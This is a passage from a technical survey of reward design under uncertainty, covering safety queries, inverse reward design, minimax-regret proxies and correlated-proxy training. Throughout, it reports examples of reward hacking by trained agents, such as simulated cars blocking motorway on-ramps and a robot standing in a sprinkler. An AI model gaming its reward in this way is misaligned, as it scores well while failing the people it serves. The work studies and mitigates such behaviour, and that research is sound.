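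Zhang and colleagues find the best query with two algorithms. One, DomPolicies, removes features that no good plan would change. It first finds the best policy with no unknown features locked. In the example, this policy crosses the carpet, so DomPolicies adds the carpet to a list. It then locks the carpet and solves the problem again, which adds the box and the door, and continues until it has covered every combination of listed features. It can skip a combination if an earlier solution already leaves those features unchanged. Locking only the box, for example, makes no difference to an agent whose best plan crosses the carpet. In the paper's version of this problem, with four relevant features, DomPolicies skips 11 of the 16 combinations. In the worst case, though, the number of problems to solve doubles with each relevant feature.

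MMRQ-k then searches for the query with the smallest maximum regret. It starts with any query, finds the adversary's choice of h, and adds the features that h changes to a pool. It tries other queries from the pool until the pool stops growing and it has tried or ruled out every query that the pool allows. If the one-feature search starts with the door, the adversary chooses the plan that crosses the carpet, so the algorithm tries the carpet next. The adversary then chooses the plan that only opens the door. The door is already in the pool, so the algorithm stops without considering the box. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best query from such a pool is the best overall. They also prove that the algorithm can skip a query if an earlier query's worst-case policy changes none of the features that are in the new query but not in the earlier one.

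The experiments consisted of 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and one guaranteed safe route. MMRQ-k matched exhaustive search in every case, and its running time grew much more slowly with k than that of exhaustive search. Chain of Adversaries, a greedy method that builds the query step by step, did well for small k but fell behind as k increased. The difference was largest when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant features. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random queries worked well. MMRQ-k also had lower regret on average than the greedy method when each feature had a fixed probability of being free, unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

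On larger problems, the agent may have to use an approximate search to choose its query. It could then ask a less useful question, but the approximation could not make it act unsafely, because it still computes its policy with every unanswered feature locked. This protection depends on correct answers and on the list of features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge agrees with the user's, so a user who absent-mindedly lets the agent move a box of glassware gets no further warning.

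### When no safe plan is known

If every route to the switch changes a feature that the robot isn't sure it may change, the robot has no plan it knows is safe to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe way to reach its goal or proves that none exists. The robot knows the probability that each uncertain feature is free to change, and it tries to keep the expected number of questions small.

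Suppose two routes both cross a carpet, and one also requires moving a box while the other requires opening a door. The robot can prove that no safe route exists by finding a locked feature on each route, which means either a locked carpet or both a locked box and a locked door. To prove that a safe route exists, it has to find a free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all the routes if they were locked. Those sets are the carpet alone and the box with the door, so the robot needs a free carpet and either a free box or a free door.

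Both tasks are versions of the set-cover problem, in which someone has to hit every set on a list with as few choices as possible. The robot does not know in advance which list it will be able to finish. A simple rule scores each feature by the share of both lists that asking about it would cover on average. If the carpet is free with probability 0.5 and the box and the door each with probability 0.6, the carpet scores

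0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75

The first term is the chance that the carpet is free times the share of blocking sets that contain it, and the second is the chance that it is locked times the share of routes that cross it. The box and the door score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the carpet first and needs 1.7 questions on average. If the robot instead asked first about the route most likely to be safe, it would start with the box or the door, because each is more likely to be free than the carpet, and would need 2.24 questions on average.

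The simple rule does worse when one outcome is much more likely. If the carpet is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to prove it is to ask about the box and the door. The simple rule still starts with the carpet and takes 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which estimates how many questions each outcome would require and weights the estimates by the outcomes' probabilities, takes 2.09.

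In tests with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible expected number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, while the rules took a fraction of that. The second rule was slightly better and slightly slower. It also came closest to the best achievable result on a larger grid with 40 carpets. There, the robot spent five seconds listing routes and blocking sets, then worked with the ones it had found.

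### Questions chosen for information

The 2020 method uses probabilities to decide what to ask, but it still treats each answer as correct. Bayesian methods also allow for mistaken answers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends the inference from a written reward by having the designer choose several times from a short list of rewards.

In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer can write almost any proxy, so the choice reveals only which behaviour is best in training. A short list of proxies can leave out the best behaviour and make the designer compare worse ones. In the paper's example, Alice designs a flight-shopping agent. She adjusts its reward until it picks a non-stop flight for $7, but never mentions that she dislikes overnight flights, and the agent later buys one. If she first had to choose between a reward that makes the agent buy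 an overnight flight for $6 and one that makes it buy a daytime flight for $8, her choice of the more expensive flight would reveal the dislike.

Mindermann and colleagues select the list with the greatest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true reward. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the designer would answer almost at random.

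Information gain and regret can favour different questions. In case A, suppose that w is equally likely to take any value from −6 to 0 and that the designer never makes mistakes. Asking whether w is at least −3 provides one bit of information, because each answer is equally likely. Asking whether w is at least −2 provides only 0.92 bits, but the answer settles the choice of route. The extra information from the first question is useless if the robot only makes this trip, but it may help if the robot later faces other maps, where the routes could be equally good at a different value of w.

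The simulated tests used 20 questions about flights or a 10-by-10 grid, each with 20 features. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to better performance in new environments than full inverse reward design, although longer lists did better at first. Choosing lists to be informative improved the results further. Building a list one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

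Long lists of complicated rewards may be hard to compare, so Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer set the weights of one or a few features while the algorithm fixes the others. The designer could do this with sliders and watch the behaviour change. These questions worked well even when the true reward included interactions between features and the rewards in the questions did not. But when the inference wrongly assumed no interactions, more answers narrowed the posterior around a wrong reward, and performance in new environments stayed poor.

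The method allows for mistakes through β, which measures the designer's skill in ordinary inverse reward design. Suppose that w = 0 and w = −6 are equally likely in case A, β is 0.5 as in the tests, and the designer chooses between the two routes. If w is −6, the designer has a 1.8% chance of picking the short route by mistake. After that mistake, the probability of w = −6 falls to 2%, but two later choices of the long route would raise it to 58%.

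This recovery depends on mistakes being independent. A designer who misunderstands the terrain will choose the short route every time, and the posterior will move further from the truth with each answer. Mindermann and colleagues also found that the method learns slowly if β is too low and can infer too much from the answers if β is too high. Their test was favourable because the simulated designer was exactly as accurate as the inference assumed.

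The method still learns nothing about features absent from training, so Liampas collects new environments in batches. With ten environments in a batch, one question identified the true reward, but the designer had to answer it ten times, once for each environment. With a single training environment, the reward was still not fully identified after about 50 answers. When each new batch also introduced new features, the method needed about 40 answers.

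Liampas tried asking for one overall answer per batch, but the posterior then failed to settle on a single reward. A reward can produce good behavior on some maps and bad behavior on others, so the designer's overall choice is ambiguous. While the posterior was still wide, caution also often kept the robot near its starting point, and it ignored routes that were valuable and reasonably safe. The answers were again simulated, so it is unclear how well people would handle the comparisons.

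### Choosing the environment

A robot can look for environments in which its current reward may fail, instead of waiting to encounter them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward for a few environments. The robot infers a posterior from that reward and uses it to propose another environment. The designer watches the robot there and revises the reward, either for the new environment alone or for all of them.

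An environment where the delivery robot can save steps by crossing unfamiliar ground would be useful, because candidate rewards with different values of w lead to different routes there. He and Dragan therefore choose the environment with the greatest expected information gain. To save computation, they score each environment as if the designer would respond by writing the true reward exactly. They still have to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every candidate environment.

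They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. Crowding was a poor predictor of failure, perhaps because earlier versions of the reward already handled crowded roads. One of the crashes happened on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

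He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the true utility, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation in new environments, including collisions and driving off the road. The proposed environments led to rewards with the fewest violations on average. Some of the failures the experts rated most serious involved none of the seven violations. In several, the car narrowly avoided a collision, so an automatic collision test would have passed them.

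This gives the designer a chance to notice an omission. A designer who sees the robot crush fragile ground can add a feature for it, and the method then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier rewards with the new feature included. But the robot can propose only environments its simulator can produce, and it selects those where rewards it can already represent disagree. Until someone adds a feature for fragile ground, a map that contains it would come up only by chance. He and Dragan don't guarantee that the method will find failures, and they note that building a realistic distribution of environments is an open problem.

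### Repairing the proxy from preferences

Designers can also keep the reward they wrote and correct the parts that go wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction to this proxy reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a proxy but serves the designer's aims badly.

The method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might come from simple rules or an earlier system and need not be very good. The designer says which of two complete runs they prefer. The method assumes that the probability of preferring run 1 is

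1 / (1 + exp(−(r(1) − r(2))))

where r(1) and r(2) are the runs' total true rewards. It adjusts the correction to fit the preferences, retrains the policy and repeats.

Preferences alone do not determine which rewards to correct. Suppose the proxy for case A has w = 0, so it gives the short route 6 and the long route 2, but the designer prefers the long route. The method could reverse the ranking by lowering the reward for unfamiliar ground by more than 2 per cell or by raising the reward for dirt, but a higher reward for dirt would also raise the scores of long detours on other maps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise corrections to the preferred run when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, which pushes the change onto the other run. When the proxy ranked the pair correctly, they penalise corrections to both runs.

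These penalties suit proxies that overrate bad behaviour, such as those missing a cost term. They fade over time so that the method can still correct other kinds of error. In one test, the method still did better than the alternatives when the proxy penalised the best policies instead of overrating bad ones.

The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid world. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the original policy kept restrictions high when few people were infected. After two updates, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every competing method on three of the four tasks and tied with the best on traffic, and by the end no competitor had done better on any task. Learning a whole reward from preferences usually needed more data and often gave unstable results, because small changes in the reward could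 change the policy a lot.

Each result averages only three training runs, and the preferences came from a simulated designer who judged by the true reward and made random mistakes of the kind the method assumes. The theory guarantees that the tested version's policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy, but only if the preferences contain no noise and reflect how far each compared run falls short of the best possible decisions. A separate bound on the total loss during learning applies to a version that explores more widely, when the true reward is linear in known features.

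Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained on the repaired rewards for longer. Performance stayed the same or improved on the pandemic and traffic tasks, but it eventually deteriorated on the insulin task, so that repaired reward still contained errors that further optimisation could exploit.

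## Choosing one reward for an agent that will optimise it

Questions rarely narrow the feasible set to a single utility, but most reinforcement learning algorithms accept only a single reward. A designer who stops asking while w could still lie anywhere between −6 and 0 has to choose one value. Regan and Boutilier avoid this difficulty because their method returns a policy, whereas here the designer chooses only the proxy reward and the agent picks the policy.

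### The two-level problem

A best-responding agent follows some policy that is optimal under the proxy r̂. Call the set of such policies B(r̂). If it contains more than one policy, the designer has no control over which one the agent follows. A cautious designer assumes the worst and solves

min over r̂ of [ max over f in B(r̂) of MR(f, U) ]

where MR(f, U) is the maximum regret of f over the feasible set U. The problem has two levels because the designer must solve the agent's own optimisation problem in order to score each proxy.

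In case A, the score depends only on which side of −2 the proxy's weight falls.

| Weight w in the proxy | Agent's behaviour | Maximum regret, best tie-break | Maximum regret, worst tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −2 | Short route | 8 | 8 |
| Exactly −2 | Either route, or any mixture | 8/3 | 8 |
| Below −2 | Long route | 4 | 4 |

If the designer chooses −2, the agent's best responses tie, and the designer can only hope that it picks the ideal mixture. A designer who wants a unique response can instead choose a lower value and accept 4.

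Wu and colleagues give an example in which the designer's whole payoff depends on how the agent breaks a tie. A defender wants to lure an attacker past a decoy on a small grid and has 1 unit of reward to place there. Placing all of it makes the path past the decoy worth 3 to the attacker, the same as a path that avoids it, and placing any less makes the decoy path strictly worse. The defender gets 1 if the attacker happens to take the decoy path and 0 otherwise.

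### The least favourable prior

Every minimax-regret policy is optimal for one fixed reward, and in case A that reward has weight w = −2.

To see why, let the adversary move first and choose a probability distribution over the candidates instead of a single one. The expected regret of a policy f is then

E[V(r)] − r̄ · f

where V(r) is the best achievable value under r, and r̄ is the mean reward. Only the last term depends on f, so the designer minimises expected regret by optimising r̄, which leaves a regret of E[V(r)] − V(r̄). The distribution that makes this remainder largest is the least favourable prior. By the minimax theorem, the largest remainder equals the minimax regret, so the adversary loses nothing by moving first.

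A minimax-regret policy with maximum regret δ has an expected regret of at most δ under the least favourable prior, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. No policy has an expected regret below δ under that prior, so this policy's expected regret is exactly δ. It is therefore one of the optimal policies for r̄.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies the same argument to deciding when to stop collecting data, and relies on Abraham Wald's 1950 theorems to establish that the prior exists. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that in an arbitrary decision problem the minimax theorem may fail and a least favourable prior may not exist. Neither problem arises here if the MDP is finite and the feasible set is a polytope, because the adversary then needs only the polytope's corners.

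In case A, suppose the adversary puts probability q on w = −6 and the rest on w = 0. The best achievable value is 2 when w = −6 and 6 when w = 0, so it averages 6 − 4q. Under the mean weight of −6q, the short route is worth 6 − 12q and the long route is worth 2. The remainder is therefore 8q when q is below 1/3 and 4 − 4q when q is above it. It peaks at q = 1/3, where it equals 8/3 and the mean weight is −2.

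The remainder is also how much a designer who holds those probabilities would gain, on average, by learning the true utility before the robot sets out. The least favourable prior is therefore the one that makes this knowledge most valuable.

If the minimax-regret policy is a mixture, the policies in it must have equal value under r̄, because a best-responding agent mixes only policies that are equally good. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) restates the matching fact about zero-sum games, that if a rule is the only best response to some least favourable prior, it is the only equilibrium rule. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies how to choose the best of several treatments after a trial, and there too the best rule against the least favourable prior is deterministic except for ties.

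The mean reward under the least favourable prior is useful for proving things about robust policies, but it is a poor reward to give an agent because it can leave options tied, even when the designer has no need to mix. In case B, this prior is the weighting that showed why mixing does not help there: 1/3 on the candidate with g = 4 and w = −6, and 2/3 on the one with g = 10 and w = 0. Its mean reward has g = 8 and w = −2, which makes all three options worth 0. The tie includes all three because taking the short route one time in three and otherwise staying at home has a maximum regret of 4, the same as the long route. A robot given this reward might take the short route, which has a maximum regret of 12. Setting g = 9 and w = −3 instead makes the long route worth 1, staying at home 0 and the short route −1.

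### Which policies a reward can induce

If the designer can set a separate reward for every state and action, the best achievable score in the two-level problem is the smallest maximum regret of any deterministic policy.

No proxy can beat that score. B(r̂) always consists of deterministic policies and their mixtures, and a mixture's maximum regret cannot exceed the largest among its components, so the worst way to break a tie is always a deterministic policy. To reach the score, the designer gives a reward of 1 for each action that the best deterministic policy takes and 0 for any other action. An agent then loses reward if it departs from the policy in any state it reaches. A best proxy always exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues note that in leader-follower games in general, a leader who expects ties to be broken against them may have no optimal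 choice.

A proxy of this kind only transmits a policy that the designer has already worked out. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies how to do this well, adjusting the rewards as the learner's policy changes until that policy matches a target supplied by the designer. In the worst case it analyses, each update rules out one more unwanted action, so the learner needs about as many updates as there are actions.

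Most designers write a reward as weights on a few features, and such rewards can induce fewer policies. For example, a map might have three routes to a delivery worth 20, with w again between −6 and 0.

| Route | Steps | Unfamiliar cells | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Middle | 11 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If the robot must take one route outright, the middle one is the best hedge. But an agent prefers it to the direct route only if w is below −3.5, and to the detour only if w is above −2.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the agent never takes the middle route, and its maximum regret is 12 for every choice of w. An agent that planned with the whole set of candidates could take the middle route, with a maximum regret of 7, or toss a fair coin between the other two, with a maximum expected regret of 6. A hedge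 is often slightly worse than the best option under every candidate, and an agent that optimises any one of them will then never choose it.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same obstacle in a task with no uncertainty about values (*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a third place between them. It can meet both requirements by choosing at random between its two available moves at each step. But no fixed weights on the three places guarantee that an optimal agent will meet them. If one region has a higher weight, an optimal agent never goes back to the other, and if the weights are equal, it loses nothing by ignoring one of them.

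To fix this, they include the weights in the agent's state and keep changing them while the agent runs, raising a region's weight when the agent has neglected it. They prove that the agent then almost surely meets the requirements over the long run and comes close to the best achievable value. The weights never settle, so the designer cannot stop the process and keep the final reward.

The robot's designer could do something similar in case A by making the reward depend on the trip number. With w = −1.9 on every third trip and −2.1 on the others, the robot takes the short route exactly one time in three, and no tie arises. Over three trips the maximum regret is 8, or 8/3 per trip, which matches the ideal mixture. Someone must number the trips, and the agent must be able to read the number.

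### Leaving a margin

A weight of −2.000001 gives the robot in case A a unique best response, but a tiny error would undo it. Wu and colleagues therefore look for rewards well inside the region where the agent's best response stays the same. They call the distance to the edge of that region the margin, and find the reward with the largest margin by solving a mixed-integer linear program. Such a reward protects the designer against ties and against an agent that perceives a slightly different reward than the designer wrote.

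It also protects against an agent that optimises imperfectly. In their model, the agent adds a bonus for randomness, scaled by a constant τ, so it sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. The designer then loses at most a fraction

2τ log k / (b(1 − γ))

of the best payoff, where k is the number of actions and b is the gap, under the agent's own reward, between its best deterministic policy and the next best that is not tied with it. In case A, that gap is 0.2 at w = −2.1 and 2 at w = −3, so the lower weight gives the designer ten times the tolerance.

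In their experiments, the benefit of the margin varied widely. On a graph of possible attacks on a computer network, the standard method and the margin method both had a predicted payoff of 0.655 for the defender. When ties went against the defender, the standard solution's payoff fell to 0.248, while the margin solution's stayed at 0.655. On one grid the difference was much smaller, about 0.40 against 0.433, and on another it almost vanished. The margin was possible because the defender had budget to spare. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the kind of payoff they study, a solution with a positive margin exists exactly when the defender can reach the best payoff without using the whole budget.

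Imperfect optimisation can occasionally help a designer who is unsure of their own utility. Suppose the robot in case A chooses only between the two routes, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ) and τ = 1. At w = −2.35 the long route is worth 0.7 more than the short one, so the robot takes the short route almost exactly one time in three. This mixture, which a perfect optimiser would produce only by chance, is now the agent's only possible response. But the designer has to know τ. If it were really 0.1, the robot would take the short route about once in 1,100 trips, and the maximum regret would be back at 4.

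### One penalty, several maps

A proxy reward that works on one map can fail on another. With w = −2.1, the long route in case A is worth 2 and the short one 1.8, so the robot takes the long route. On a second map, crossing 2 unfamiliar cells saves 5 steps instead of 4. The proxy deducts 4.2 for the crossing, which is less than the 5 saved, so the robot crosses. But the detour has the lower maximum regret, because it loses at most 5, while crossing loses 7 if the ground is fragile. An agent that held the whole set of candidate rewards would recompute the regrets and take the detour.

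The designer could have prevented this failure by writing −3, the midpoint of the range. When the robot chooses between crossing n cells and taking a detour that is k steps longer, the detour loses k at worst and the crossing loses 6n − k at worst. Crossing therefore has the smaller worst-case loss when k is above 3n, and a robot with a weight of −3 crosses in exactly those cases. So for a choice between two routes that differ in this way, a fixed penalty of −3 does as well on every map as choosing the best route directly.

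That no longer holds with a third route. An example is the three-route map from the table above, with the middle route shortened to 7 steps and the detour to 12.

| Map | Best outright choice | Its maximum regret | Weights that induce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 2 cells saves 4 steps | Detour | 4 | Below −2 |
| Crossing 2 cells saves 5 steps | Detour | 5 | Below −2.5 |
| Three routes | Middle route | 7 | Between −2.5 and −1.5 |

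No single weight leads the robot to the right route on both the second and third maps. Suppose it makes one trip on each of the three maps. With a weight between −2.5 and −2, it takes the middle route on the third map but crosses on the second, and if the ground is fragile it loses 7 on each, or 14 in total. With a weight below −2.5, it takes the detour on every map and loses 17 in total if the ground is harmless. Weights above −2 do worse still. An agent with the whole set can make the best outright choice on each map and lose at most 12 in total.

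The difference between 14 and 12 is small because the designer in this example knows all three maps and can choose the weight to suit them. Usually the designer does not know where the agent will end up. Similarly, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right size for a penalty that stands in for a constraint depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer may not know either. An agent could make up for some of this if it knew which map the designer had in mind. It could then treat −2.1 as evidence that the long route was right on that map, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose for any proxy. A plain best-responding agent instead optimises the reward as written in every environment.

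*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines an extreme version of this arrangement, in which an agent with full knowledge of its environment optimises a proxy that the designer chose without that knowledge. The paper measures in bits how much information the proxy carries about the true reward, and shows that the designer has to supply at least that much. Under its conditions, a safe proxy needs impractically many bits, although a policy chosen at random is harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over, but a highly capable one that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it. The paper finds that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The result describes when fixed proxies fail, but it doesn't provide a way to find the proxy with the smallest maximum regret.

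### The optimal reward problem

Another line of research judges each reward by how well a particular agent does when it learns from that reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced this approach in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which asked how evolution could have shaped the rewards that animals respond to. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, defines the optimal reward function for a given agent as the one, among those the agent could use, that leads to the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments. A fitness function scores the agent's whole lifetime. It corresponds to the designer's true utility, and the definition assumes that it is known.

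Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that even when the designer knows the true utility, giving the agent a different reward can make up for the agent's limitations. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors but can see a worm only when on top of it. Rewarded only for eating, the bird ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward they found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently. With that reward, the bird ate about 7 worms per 100 steps. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate between 11 and 12 per 100 steps.

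In another experiment the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. The modified reward helped most at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference once the bird could plan 8 steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's own. Later the same year, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presented a method that improves the reward during the agent's lifetime.

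That conjecture doesn't help designers who are unsure of their own utility, because they have no true reward to copy. Even a perfect agent in case A needs someone to choose between −1.9 and −2.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the formal problem from Singh and colleagues but locate the limitation in the designer. Their method starts from an existing proxy, so it doesn't determine which proxy an uncertain designer should write.

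Published solutions to the full two-level problem, in which the designer is uncertain of her own utility, are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Wu and colleagues study a problem of similar form, but their designer knows her own payoff. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the agent a single reward while the true reward is uncertain, but they revise the agent's reward after every round of feedback instead of choosing it once.

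*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, and trains a policy against the worst reward compatible with the proxy. That reward depends on how often the policy visits each state and action, so it changes as the policy learns, and the designer could not write it in advance as a fixed function.

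## Training against the worst reward compatible with the proxy

The planning methods for minimax regret start from a list of states and a set of inequalities on the reward. A designer who trains a neural network to control traffic or dose insulin rarely has either, but does have a proxy and often an existing policy with acceptable behaviour, such as a simple controller or a network that imitates human drivers. Two related methods use the proxy and this policy to build the feasible set of rewards. They assume that the proxy is a fair guide to the true utility within the policy's usual behaviour, and make no assumption about how the two are related elsewhere.

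### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that a designer writes a reward by imagining some typical behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with what they want under that behaviour. For example, in a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers, a designer who wants short journeys might reward average speed, because the two go together in ordinary traffic.

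We take the existing policy as the reference policy. A proxy is correlated if its values correlate positively with the true rewards on state-action pairs drawn in proportion to the reference policy's visitation frequencies. We call this correlation ρ (the papers write r, which already stands for a reward here). Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring correlation rules out the case where the proxy is the exact opposite of the true reward, and requiring a loss relative to the reference policy separates hacking from a mediocre result.

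The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the main road then flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A high correlation does not protect against an omission that the reference policy rarely encounters. Suppose that in case A, out of every 100 trips, an existing controller sends the robot the long way on 50 and the short way on 1, and cancels 49. If each trip is a single choice of route, these shares are the visitation frequencies.

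| Option | Controller's share | Proxy (w = 0) | True utility (w = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1% | 6 | −6 |
| Long route | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Staying put | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.48, and the controller's average true value is 0.94. A robot that optimises the proxy always takes the short route and gets −6. If the controller had never taken the short route, the correlation would be exactly 1 for every value of w, and the robot would still get −6.

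Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for departing from the reference policy's visitation frequencies. They measure the departure with the χ² divergence:

χ² = [sum over s and a of f(s, a)² / f_ref(s, a)] − 1

The frequencies here sum to one, and the divergence is zero when the two policies behave alike. Let x be the policy's gain over the reference in proxy reward, divided by the proxy's standard deviation on the reference policy's pairs. They prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

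(x − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

and they train the policy to maximise the part in the outer brackets.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions instead of visitation frequencies, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but they can differ widely over many steps. With a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a robot that always takes the short route, the χ² divergence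 is 99, while the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6.

They tested the penalties in five environments. In the language model environment, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. In the simplest environment, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes every plant appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

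| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| Proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on visitation | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every environment. The χ² penalty on visitation beat the reference policy in every environment, although in the pandemic environment it closed only about 11% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward has no way to find that strength.

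### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, replaces this lower bound with an exact worst case. The feasible set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's pairs is exactly ρ. The set also fixes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards on those pairs. Changing either one only shifts or rescales every policy's worst-case value, so Liu and colleagues use 0 and 1 and put the proxy on the same scale. The policy then solves

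max over f of min over r in the set of (r · f)

Every candidate gives the reference policy a value of zero, so r · f is the policy's improvement over the reference.

To find the worst reward, note that any member of the set is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy, and it is all that the adversary controls. Let L(s, a) be f(s, a) / f_ref(s, a), the policy's use of a pair relative to the reference policy's. The change in behaviour, L − 1, splits in the same way. One part is proportional to the proxy and has size x, and the rest has size √(χ² − x²). The adversary does the most damage by pointing the remainder directly against the rest:

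r*(s, a) = ρ r̂(s, a) − √(1 − ρ²) × (L(s, a) − 1 − x r̂(s, a)) / √(χ² − x²)

This reward is low for things that the policy does much more often than the reference, except where the increase is in proportion to the proxy. The policy's value under it is

ρx − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − x²)

and this is what the max-min policy maximises.

Liu and colleagues derive the formula with Lagrange multipliers, which do not always find a minimum when the feasible set is not convex. The feasible set here is not convex, because averaging two of its members reduces their spread. But for a given mean and correlation, the remaining choices form a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has only one local minimum, its lowest point.

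The formula is also a lower bound on the policy's true improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits. Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and has a χ² divergence of 2, so √(χ² − x²) is 1. If ρ is 0.8, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If ρ is 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.19 and −0.22 for these two cases.

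For a policy with a positive proxy gain, both bounds are positive exactly when x² exceeds (1 − ρ²) χ², so they certify the same policies. But the exact bound changes which policy scores highest, especially when the correlation is low. Dividing the exact bound by ρ gives a penalty factor of √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is 9.9 at ρ = 0.1. The corresponding factor in the older bound, √(1 − ρ²), never exceeds 1.

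In the robot example, only two rewards have a correlation of 0.48 with the proxy and the same mean and spread as the true utility. One is the true utility, and the other assigns 13.0 to the short route, 0.9 to the long route and 0.8 to staying put. Always taking the short route scores lower under the true utility than under the other reward, so the exact formula gives the robot's actual loss relative to the controller, 6.94. The older bound allows a loss of 10.98. The max-min policy takes the short route on 5.7% of trips and the long route on the rest, and is worth 1.55 under both rewards. It takes the short route more often than the controller did because that route is so valuable under the second reward.

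### Restricting the adversary to known features

That second reward is far-fetched. With g and the step cost as in case A, it would require a bonus of about 146 for each unfamiliar cell, but the designer knows that w is at most zero.

A linear version by Liu and colleagues uses such knowledge by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The adversary therefore chooses only the weights, subject to the same conditions on correlation, mean and spread. The algorithm first transforms the features so that they no longer overlap on the reference policy's pairs, which works only if that policy's behaviour is varied enough to separate them. Each weight then has a simple formula that depends on three multipliers, which a numerical solver finds. The algorithm improves the policy against these weights and repeats the process. In the robot example, restricting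 the sign of w leaves w = −6 as the only candidate, and the robot always takes the long route.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The guarantee disappears if the policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits. The reward there has no effect on the correlation, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. A max-min policy avoids all such pairs in theory, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate L from samples and may miss them.

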